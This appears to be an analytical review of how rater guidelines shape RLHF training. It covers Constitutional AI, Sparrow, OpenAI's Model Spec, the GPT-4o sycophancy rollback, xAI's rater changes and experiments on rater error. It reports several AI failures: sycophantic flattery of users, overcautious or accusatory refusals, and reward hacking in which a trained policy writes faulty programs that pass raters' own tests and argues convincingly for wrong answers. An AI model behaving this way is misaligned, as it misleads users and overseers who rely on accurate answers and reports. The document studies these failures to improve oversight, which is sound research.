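The AI judge used written principles to compare replies, much as human raters use guidelines. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the judge had to identify the less harmful reply and choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The judge labeled 182,831 pairs of replies this way, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

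The resulting assistants were virtually never evasive. The principles for the judge don't fully explain this, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on answers that another model had criticised and rewritten, and those answers were already rarely evasive.

Too much training on the AI judge's preferences produced a new exploit. The assistants responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases of comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory replies and overreactions, and thought this improved the assistants' behaviour.

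Here the new wording did change the training labels, although the judge was a model. The evidence is only an impression, since the researchers gave no measurements for this change. They also describe several other remedies, including using many principles and less extreme labels, so it is hard to say how much the rewriting contributed.

With an AI judge, a developer can at least replace old labels easily by changing a principle and having the model label every pair again. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave faster revision without new human labels as one reason for their method. OpenAI later developed a related method, rule-based rewards, in which a language model grades replies against short rules, for example that a refusal should not be judgmental. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives a similar reason for the method, that human feedback may become outdated when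 safety policies change. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* adds that, without precise instructions to human annotators, safety data may make a model overly cautious or judgmental.

Both companies turned to AI judges at this point, for good practical reasons. This is unfortunate for the present question, because testing better instructions for human raters would have shown whether the wording had been the problem.

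### Separate questions for separate rules

DeepMind changed what it asked the human raters whose judgments trained its policy. Its dialogue agent Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) answers questions with the help of web sources. The researchers broke down good dialogue into plain-language rules, such as "Do not pretend to have a human identity", and asked raters about each rule separately. They then trained reward models to score a reply against a given rule. OpenAI's raters had also answered separate questions about InstructGPT's outputs, but OpenAI trained its reward model on their overall rankings.

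Asking raters about each rule separately spares them some difficult weighing. A rater can report that a reply falsely presents the model as human without deciding whether this matters more than the reply's helpfulness. The developer then decides how much each rule should count, and should be able to change those weights without collecting new labels. If the developer adds a rule, raters need to judge replies against that rule only. Separate questions would not prevent evasive replies by themselves, since a canned refusal can satisfy every rule about harm. The developer would still need raters to judge helpfulness and would have to give those judgments enough weight.

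Sparrow's raters also saw evidence from its sources for factual claims when they compared replies. This addresses the difficulty of checking facts more directly, because raters can read the evidence without looking for it. The evidence supported Sparrow's answers to factual questions 78% of the time. In the remaining cases, a careful rater could have noticed that it didn't.

When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. This is encouraging, but the comparison tests the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the separate questions contributed. Measuring that would require training a second policy with the same amount of labeling effort from raters who gave a single overall judgment of each reply.

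## Company documents and press reports on raters of deployed assistants, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind described the raters in their research projects in some detail. Less is public about the people who rate deployed assistants, and much of it comes from company posts and press reports on staffing. A company's post is good evidence of what it wanted raters to do but weaker evidence of what they did. Reporters who see internal emails or talk to unnamed employees can uncover unannounced changes, but they can rarely tell how those changes affected the model.

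### ChatGPT's reviewers and political bias

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users shared answers that they considered politically biased or offensive. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company accepted many of these complaints as valid and explained how it worked with raters, whom it calls reviewers. These reviewers rated possible outputs for a range of example prompts, following guidelines that covered a few categories of request. Some guidelines were specific, such as a rule against completing requests for illegal content, and others were much more general, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

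OpenAI also met its reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. This is a sensible way to settle hard cases, but a clarification in a meeting can change how raters label without changing the written guidelines, so even a complete archive of them would omit some revisions.

With the post, OpenAI released the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics. A catalogue entry, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, lists requests for inappropriate content and "culture war" topics among its subjects. A post on the personal blog timboucher.ca, *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide* (2023), quotes an instruction that the assistant should supply an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers" when a user asks for one.

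This example is useful because a rater who knows only that the assistant should avoid taking positions might prefer an answer full of caveats, or one that adds the case against fossil fuels. The example makes clear that the user should simply get the argument. It is also easy to apply, since any rater can see whether an answer contains qualifiers.

As noted on timboucher.ca, the released document is dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI can't have written it in response to the complaints. If reviewers were already working under it, users were finding bias in a model whose raters had been told not to favor any political group. Reviewers may have misapplied those instructions or shared a political leaning they didn't notice. The reward model may have generalized badly from their labels, or the bias may have come from pretraining, which OpenAI also named as a source.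 Showing the disputed answers to reviewers again would have helped distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

OpenAI promised reviewers clearer instructions about bias and about controversial figures and themes. It also planned to publish aggregate demographic information about reviewers, because it saw the makeup of the group as another potential source of bias, but this plan did not include changing the group. In its main posts of 2025 and 2026 on model behavior, OpenAI did not give this information or report whether clearer instructions had reduced the bias.

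### The Model Spec as guidance for raters

In May 2024 OpenAI published its *Model Spec* (2024), a much fuller account of how its models should behave. It intended the Spec as guidelines for researchers and data labelers who create data for RLHF. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, repeated this and called the labelers "AI trainers". OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form, but had based parts of it on documents it already used for RLHF. The Spec therefore gives some idea of what raters had been reading, though outsiders can't tell which parts they had seen.

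A public document like OpenAI's Model Spec also helps people decide whether an odd behavior is an exploit. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the Spec because it helps distinguish intended behavior from side effects. For example, a user who gets a one-sentence refusal might suspect that training had gone wrong, but OpenAI wanted refusals to be that short and never preachy.

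For hard questions, the Spec ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A rater who followed this ranking would mark down InstructGPT's hedged answer about what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, if she knew the pumpkin would very likely explode.

OpenAI's ranking alone doesn't settle whether a rater who is unsure if an answer is right should reward a hedge. Suppose she thinks the answer has a probability p of being right, and gives 4 points to a confident right answer, 3 to a hedged right answer, 2 to no answer, 1 to a hedged wrong answer and 0 to a confident wrong answer. On average, a confident answer is worth 4p points, a hedged one 1 + 2p, and no answer 2. The confident answer does best when p is above 0.5, and no answer does best when p is below it, so she should never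 strictly prefer a hedge. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, a confident answer is worth 8p − 4 on average, and a hedge does best when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83. Both scales fit OpenAI's ranking, but they would produce quite different labels.

OpenAI said that the assistant should adjust its hedging when a mistake could do serious harm. The 12 February 2025 edition kept the ranking and added a rule of thumb that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever this would or should influence what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). A rater could apply this more easily than a bare ranking. For example, the rule would cover doubt about a medicine dose but probably not about a piece of trivia.

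### A written rule against sycophancy

The 2024 Spec had no rule against sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy). One of its rules was that the assistant should inform people without trying to change their minds, while making them feel heard and their opinions respected. The assistant was still supposed to present the facts when a user was wrong, but a labeler in a hurry could have read the rule as a reason to prefer the more agreeable answer.

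OpenAI added a section called "Don't be sycophantic" to its Model Spec in February 2025. Under this section, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it had heard requests for critical feedback, but it did not link the new section to a fault in raters' labels.

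The rule about objective questions would be hard to apply in an ordinary comparison. If a user says he thinks the Vasa sank in 1648 and asks for confirmation, a rater who doesn't know the date can't tell whether an answer that agrees with him is sycophantic. She would also need to see what the model tells a user who suggests 1628. A developer could show raters both conversations side by side, and then even a rater who didn't know the date could notice that the model's answer had changed to suit the user. But this requires a new labeling task as well as a new guideline.

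Criticism of a user's work is easier to judge, at least in OpenAI's own example. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room, which doesn't follow the usual five-seven-five syllable pattern. The unacceptable reply praises the poem and never mentions this. The acceptable reply also praises it at length, but suggests another sensory detail and points out the missing pattern, which any rater can check by counting syllables. But a rater who learned from this example might start to approve any flattering reply that included one suggestion, and the policy could learn to add a token criticism to its praise.

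By this time OpenAI had also stopped mentioning labelers in the Spec's overview. It addressed most of the document to the model and wrote that it was training its models to align with the principles. In 2024 it was already working on ways for models to learn directly from the Spec. Labelers may have kept using the document too, but OpenAI did not confirm this in its February 2025 announcement or in its long account of the Spec a year later.

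With the new edition, OpenAI published results on a set of difficult prompts, which it wrote with the help of models and human experts. Its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024. OpenAI believed that most of the gain came from better training and some from changes to the policies. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of human labels from that of other training methods, so it provides little evidence of the Spec's value as guidance for raters. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. Their comments led to some changes in the Spec, though OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

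OpenAI's Model Spec has a public revision history. OpenAI put the text in an open repository in February 2025, and a later edition is dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025). Readers can compare changes in the wording with changes in the models, which they could not do with the InstructGPT guidelines because those revisions were undated.

### Users and testers in the GPT-4o episode

Ten weeks after publishing its rule against sycophancy, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that violated the rule. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and soon explained its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its admissions are fairly credible because they make the company look bad, but OpenAI gave few figures and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

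OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company thought that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind about flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, while the users' signal scores it two points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply loses by 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

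In effect, OpenAI had given more influence to a very large group of raters who had no guidelines. The thumbs ratings may have formed a separate signal rather than joining the labels behind an existing reward model, so this was not quite a change of rater pool as defined earlier, but it would have had a similar effect on the policy. Hired raters usually judge replies to someone else, whereas a user may be judging praise of his own poem or business plan, which matters for sycophancy. More instructions would not help much, because a company can hardly train all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). In the same announcement, as quoted on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

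Before the launch, OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of people. It tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product, and they seemed to like the new version. But if users tend to approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on such a test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in 2019.

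OpenAI asks internal experts to spend time with each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". These testers are experienced model designers who know the Spec well, so they are closer to the researchers in the summarization projects than to hired labelers. Some of them said this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, its other tests generally looked good, and it decided to trust the users' approval over the testers' doubts.

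OpenAI did not say who or what supplied the primary reward signal, so it is unclear how much hired raters contributed to the episode. If the signal came mainly from raters who followed the Spec, the episode would be modest evidence that guidelines can restrain sycophancy when raters' labels are given enough weight. We could learn almost nothing about rater guidelines from the episode if the signal came mainly from an AI model's judgments.

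OpenAI promised several changes to human review. It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, and would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even if users liked the model. It would also add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model earlier and comment on it. These changes should make it easier to find an exploit before release, but they would not alter the labels that teach a model the exploit, and OpenAI announced no new guidelines for hired raters. OpenAI removed the immediate problem without needing new human labels, first by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation) and then by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o.

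### Later wording on white lies

OpenAI's Spec of February 2025 still allowed white lies that were "necessary for being a good conversational partner". But if a man had cheated on his girlfriend, the assistant should not lie to reduce his anxiety by telling him that she would surely forgive him. It should instead admit that it can't predict her response and offer to talk the situation through.

By March 2026, OpenAI had described a stricter rule. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it wrote that the assistant should be polite but avoid white lies that could amount to sycophancy and harm the user's interests. A rater who might have accepted warm praise for a dull wedding speech under the earlier wording should probably prefer a reply that tells the user to shorten it under the stricter rule. The change fits the lesson of the GPT-4o episode, but OpenAI did not name the episode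 as its reason.

According to the same post, new wording may take time to affect a model and may not affect it as intended. OpenAI listed training that lags behind the Spec, training that accidentally teaches the wrong behavior, and models that behave correctly in training for unintended reasons. It released a set of tests covering as much of the Spec as possible and reported broad improvement from older models to newer ones. It conceded that the comparison slightly favors newer models because the tests apply recent policies to all of them. As in 2025, the results concern finished models, and OpenAI reported no test in which raters labeled the same answers under the old and new wording.

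### From generalists to specialists at xAI

The clearest reported change to a rater workforce was at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 people, a third of the data annotation team that helps train its chatbot, Grok. The company calls these workers AI tutors. According to The Decoder, it was eliminating most generalist tutor roles and planned to expand its team of specialists in fields such as science, medicine and finance "tenfold".

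Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that xAI asked tutors on a Thursday night to complete tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine by the next morning. More than 200 did so, and the layoffs followed on Friday night. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* dates the layoffs to 12 September.

All of these articles rely on Business Insider, which had seen internal messages, so they are a single source for the layoffs. xAI's own statements support only the move towards specialists. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) says that xAI pointed to a post about its hiring plans when Reuters asked about Business Insider's report.

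The reported aim was to give Grok deeper knowledge of particular fields, not to remove a known exploit. In March 2026, xAI was advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a Spanish version of a later Bloomberg report, states that the hiring was partly meant to make Grok more attractive to Wall Street firms before the stock market listing of SpaceX, which had merged with xAI.

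Specialists could still remove some exploits. Even with only three minutes, an accountant will notice a false claim about tax that would fool most people. But she has no such advantage on a medical question, where there is no particular reason to expect her to resist a confident tone. The benefit therefore depends heavily on which questions each specialist is given.

In the Vasa example, suppose historians who know the date supply one label in five, while seven in ten of the other raters still choose the wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins 56% of the comparisons. With β at 0.1, full training would still raise the wrong answer from 20% of the policy's answers to about 74%. Historians would have to supply more than two labels in seven before the right answer won most comparisons. Hiring a few historians and mixing their labels with everyone else's would not be enough, but sending them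 all the history questions might be.

xAI also recruited comedians to make Grok funnier, but they don't have this kind of expertise, because a joke has no correct answer. Using them as raters would mostly replace one set of tastes with another. It's also unclear how much of the tutors' work is comparing answers. The reports say the tutors sort and explain data and teach Grok to think through financial models, which could mean writing examples for supervised fine-tuning. That might improve Grok without changing what its reward model scores highly.

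Despite the expansion, xAI laid off more tutors in early March 2026, and by June it had paused the hiring of specialists, according to unnamed people in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) and its Spanish version. Some of them blamed an overloaded human resources department that often couldn't process new candidates, and they described the pause as temporary. The managers responsible for training Grok in finance and in medicine, law and science had also left. Days later, xAI replaced the head of the whole team, according to an internal note cited in Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

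Bloomberg put the team at hundreds of people in June 2026, compared with about 1,000 after the first layoffs. The number of specialists may have grown, but the team as a whole evidently had not. No known publication compares the specialists' labels with the generalists', or Grok's errors before and after the change.

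## Experiments on what raters approve and whether instructions change it

Outsiders rarely see the human ratings used to train a deployed assistant, but researchers can pay people to judge answers whose faults the researchers know. Several groups have done this since 2023. Far fewer have varied the instructions to test whether that changes which answers raters approve.

### Replies that agree with a false belief

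Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test conversation, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other agreed and argued convincingly for the false belief. Five raters with minimal instructions read each conversation and said which reply was better, without looking anything up. This gave 1,330 comparisons.

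Raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels by asking Anthropic's Claude 2 how likely each was to be true. The easiest level included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that Georgia produces the most peaches in the US. The instructions stayed the same, so raters probably did worse on the harder levels because they knew less about those misconceptions.

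The levels are only a rough guide to what people know. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so most of the levels barely differ in estimated probability. The researchers' defense of the measure is also somewhat circular, because it relies partly on raters having done worse at higher levels.

Raters in an ordinary project might do better or worse than these did. They might do better because the agreeable replies here were unusually persuasive. The researchers had told a model to deceive people and then kept the best of 4,096 attempts. But these raters were judging a stranger's belief, and a rater who held the belief herself would probably find agreement more attractive.

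Sharma and colleagues gave the same test to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the false, agreeable reply above a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right". It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

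A similar preference appears in labels that raters gave during ordinary work. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the Anthropic helpfulness project whose raters approved of dead links. They used GPT-4 to label which reply in each pair was more truthful, more polite and so on, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies, other things being equal, but training can amplify even a slight preference for agreement.

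### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the assumption in the Vasa example that raters trust a confident tone. The researchers had language models answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and unsure in others. Crowdworkers then checked the outputs for several kinds of error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

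The crowdworkers' instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google to check the facts. Even so, they reported factual errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative outputs, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For outputs that the models wrote without any instruction about tone, the figures were 4.3% and 20.3%. For the unsure outputs, they were 7.1% and 12.5%. (These figures leave out refusals. The unsure outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

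The authoritative outputs contained errors about twice as often as the unsure ones, but raters reported errors about three times as often in the unsure ones. If raters like these conscientiously followed a guideline that only told them to penalize falsehood, they would mark down cautious answers more often than confident ones. Giving accuracy more weight could then make the policy more confident without making it more accurate.

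The researchers' own counts are rough because they checked only 300 outputs for each kind of error, about 60 in each of five styles, and they knew what they were testing. But a few disputed cases could not explain the difference between 2% and 25%.

Pay probably explains some of it. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs they checked, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, the rater had to read a prompt and two outputs, check each output for seven kinds of error and give overall scores, which would have left few people time to look up every claim.

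### Wrong answers from a trained policy

In the experiments above, researchers deliberately made the outputs misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training would make outputs misleading without anyone intending it. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

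Raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers about passages before RLHF and 65.1% after it. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The paper reports these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points. When Wen and colleagues repeated the reading task with a more general reward model, fitted to users' preferences on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In all three cases, the policy became hardly any more accurate.

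The raters put in at least as much effort after the policy was trained as before. They used the full three minutes for each answer in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the policy was trained, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

In a pilot study for the programming task, raters had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The policy learned to write faulty programs that also passed the tests raters made up themselves. These programs were also harder to read, which made raters more dependent on testing. A guideline that tells raters exactly how to check an answer may have the same weakness, because the policy can learn to pass the prescribed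 check with a wrong answer.

But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the effect to bugs in the training. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing. According to the critique, Wen's team considered limited information a realistic part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

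Chandna and colleagues corrected one setup, the reading task with the general reward model. The policy's accuracy then rose above 70% during training, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. But they had also switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. These changes alone stopped the reward hacking even when the passages were still cut short, although the policy then learned little. The missing text may therefore not be the whole explanation. The critique is also not a full replication, because they did not repeat the human judgments or rerun the programming task. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

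The critique seriously weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a policy this misleading. It has less bearing on the findings about raters, because the bugs affected the policy's training, while the human judges had the passage in front of them. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, although they had clear instructions and earned twice as much for a correct judgment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The raters had three minutes, so no wording of the instructions would have let them read a passage that long in full.

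### What a checklist changes

No experiment found so far randomly assigns raters to different wordings of a guideline and compares the preference labels they give. The closest is a side result from Hosking and colleagues. Some of their raters scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. Others checked the same outputs for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the scores of raters who had used the checklist than with the scores of those who had not.

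Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors influenced raters' overall judgments. It probably did, but the correlations exaggerate the effect because the raters with the checklist supplied both the errors and the scores. If one of these raters wrongly believed a claim was false, she would report an error and probably also give a lower score. A rater without the checklist who knew the claim was true would have no reason to lower her score.

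In the first experiment, the checklist moved no system's average score by more than 0.13 points, but it did put MPT 30B ahead of Falcon 40B, which had narrowly led without it. This is the kind of change a developer would want, because raters had found more irrelevant, badly formatted and inconsistent answers from Falcon. But the differences are small, and in a later experiment the raters with a checklist gave every model a slightly higher average.

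Asking raters to judge each kind of error separately also did not make their judgments independent. Hosking and colleagues told raters to do this where possible, and sometimes showed them an output that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgments. This is a problem for DeepMind's approach with Sparrow, which relied on asking raters about each rule separately, because a rater who dislikes a reply may report that it breaks rules it follows.

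### How examples shape what people produce

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as rules, and people may learn more from an example than its author intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions and similar test items that crowdworkers had written for language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same pattern of words, and so did about 60% of the items workers then wrote. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

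To test whether the examples were responsible, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without them. In questions about the duration of events, 68% used the "how long" pattern when the instructions included examples, compared with 38% when they did not. In a task on working out whom or what a passage refers to, 32% of the questions asked for a name with examples in the instructions, compared with 8% without. Only ten students took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both differences are large.

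These people were writing questions, not judging answers. Raters can't copy an example's wording into a label, but they can come to treat its surface features as signs of a good answer. OpenAI's haiku example might encourage token criticism in this way.

Adding more examples to the instructions may not be enough to stop workers from copying the dominant pattern. In five of the datasets, workers used that pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions, and those instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random sample from a varied and growing collection of examples. The same could easily be done for raters, but it would then be harder to tell whether two raters disagreed because they had seen different examples.

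### Explanations for choices that raters did not make

Some developers ask raters to explain their choices, partly to check that they understood the guidelines. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of what they chose. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI replies and then justified each choice on a separate page. On four of these pages per participant, Wu secretly showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants missed the swap in 91% of the 200 cases.

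Many defended the reply they had rejected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Others gave only vague reasons, or described the reply they had originally chosen without reporting the swap.

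Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences during the task instead of reporting stable ones. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't quite show it. The participants made their original choices before the swap, and those choices could have been sound. A participant with a firm preference could still miss the swap if she skimmed the page, because she could no longer see the two replies side by side and had little reason to suspect an error.

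The result does show that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a sensible choice. This weakens OpenAI's 2020 check of its news summaries, which relied partly on raters' explanations, though it doesn't affect the researchers' count of faults in the references. For the same reason, requiring raters to justify every label may not improve the labels.

Unstable choices don't necessarily create an exploit. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer, and one label in ten then flips at random. The recorded share falls to 66%, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. The reward model still favors the same answer, but less strongly. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's data at random, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. But as Wu flipped more labels, the model's scores depended more on length. Careless labeling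 could therefore encourage long answers even if no rater prefers them.

Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. It also changed the average by 13 points out of 100, much more than would be expected if the inconsistency were purely random. Such a filter is partly a change of rater pool, and a developer would still need independent evidence that the remaining raters judged harm better.

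### Rules that raters can apply by reading

A rater can follow a rule against flattery by reading the answer. To follow a rule against falsehood, she needs knowledge, or the time and means to acquire it. If this difference decides whether a rule works, raters should notice most faults that are visible on the page and miss many of those that require research. The authoritative outputs in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues allow a rough test:

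| Fault | What a rater needs to find it | Reported by raters | Found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or length | The prompt and the output | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant content | The prompt and the output | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Repetition | The output | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Misstating the request or source text | A careful comparison of the two | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Factual error | Knowledge or research | 2.2% | 24.6% |

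Format, relevance and factual errors fit the prediction. Refusals do too, since raters in the earlier experiment agreed closely about which outputs were refusals and much less about which contained factual errors. Repetition doesn't fit, because a rater could find it without knowing the subject. Perhaps a fluent, confident style made repetition harder to notice, or the researchers applied a stricter standard. Raters could also find misstatements of the source in a summary, but they would have to check the article.

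The distinction is therefore useful but too simple. The important factor seems to be how much effort a check takes for someone with the rater's knowledge. The dead links that Anthropic's raters approved suggest that raters also need enough incentive to do even an easy check.

Raters can recognize some sycophancy, such as excessive praise, by reading the reply, but on objective questions they may also need to know whether the user is right. OpenAI has rules on both. The raters in the misconceptions experiment could always see which reply agreed with the user, but they did worse when they were probably less sure whether the user was right. A rule against agreeing with mistaken users would not have helped them identify those users, and a rule to prefer corrections would have misled them whenever the user was right. A rule against praise should be easier to follow, but none of these experiments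 tested one.

An instruction may help more when the judge already has the relevant knowledge. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful replies, and an assistant's promise to provide them, before the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, and the reward model then selected truthful replies more often. Claude 2 itself had identified most of the misconceptions as false, so its reward model may have had the information to judge them but given truth too little weight. An instruction could fix that, but it could do much less for a person who lacked the relevant knowledge, such as someone who had never heard that the sun looks white from space.

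This comparison between a person and a reward model is only suggestive. A better test would randomly assign raters to instructions with or without a rule about accuracy, then give them some questions they could answer and some they could not. If the distinction is right, the rule should improve labels mainly on the questions they could answer.

### Crowdworkers and long-serving raters

Most raters in these studies worked briefly and had little training. Wu's participants each compared about 20 pairs. Hosking and colleagues limited each rater to 200 tasks and gave them written instructions but no practice with feedback. Wen and colleagues trained raters to use the interface and checked their skill, but did not compare more and less capable raters.

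A company's raters may work on the same kind of task for months. They can ask questions, see corrections and learn that one model tends to invent quotations while another writes programs that fail on large numbers. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and training could partly reduce the influence of first impressions. If so, a well-run team would have lower error rates than the ones they reported.

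Experience could also make raters worse. People who label all day may get tired, learn how little checking their supervisors will accept, or get used to a style that once seemed odd. The 2019 raters who apparently looked for copied sentences may have been getting faster at the wrong task. An hour-long study can't show which of these effects would be larger after six months.

These studies also can't show how raters and a policy affect each other over time, because none of them changed the outputs in response to participants' judgments. A company's raters label new outputs from a policy that has trained on their earlier choices. By the time they have learned to notice invented statistics, the policy may be producing misleading quotations from real sources instead.

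## Experiments on training raters to recognise known failures

A developer who finds an exploit will usually want to show it to raters before they label anything else. If the policy has learned to state false things emphatically, the developer can collect thirty such answers, explain what is wrong with each, and ask raters to look out for more. This training may make raters better at telling false answers from true ones, or it may only teach them to dislike emphatic answers, in which case they will still approve of falsehoods stated calmly.

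No public trial found so far compares the preference labels of raters trained to spot sycophancy, false confidence or padding with those of untrained raters. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with a much simpler task, decades of research on people who rate employees, and attempts to teach people to detect lies.

### Teaching a rule for comparing paths

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people how to compare paths through a simple game. A van on a grid loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers explained the scoring to everyone, then asked which of two short paths from the same starting point was better.

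They taught one group to pick the path with the higher score so far, and another to pick the path from which the van could still reach the higher final score. These rules can conflict. Suppose the van starts eight moves from its destination. On one path it makes three moves directly away from it and picks up a coin, for a score of −2. On the other it makes three moves towards the destination, for a score of −3. The first path has the higher score so far, but if there are no more coins, the van can finish with 42 points from the second path and only 37 from the first.

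Each group had ten people, and each person labelled 50 pairs. The trained groups learned to calculate the quantity used in their rule and saw a worked example. They then practised on two sets of six pairs with feedback, and between the sets the researchers told them how not to choose. Untrained people followed the score-so-far rule in 53.7% of their choices, compared with 75.5% for people trained on it. For the final-score rule, the figures were 68.8% for untrained people and 75.4% for trained people.

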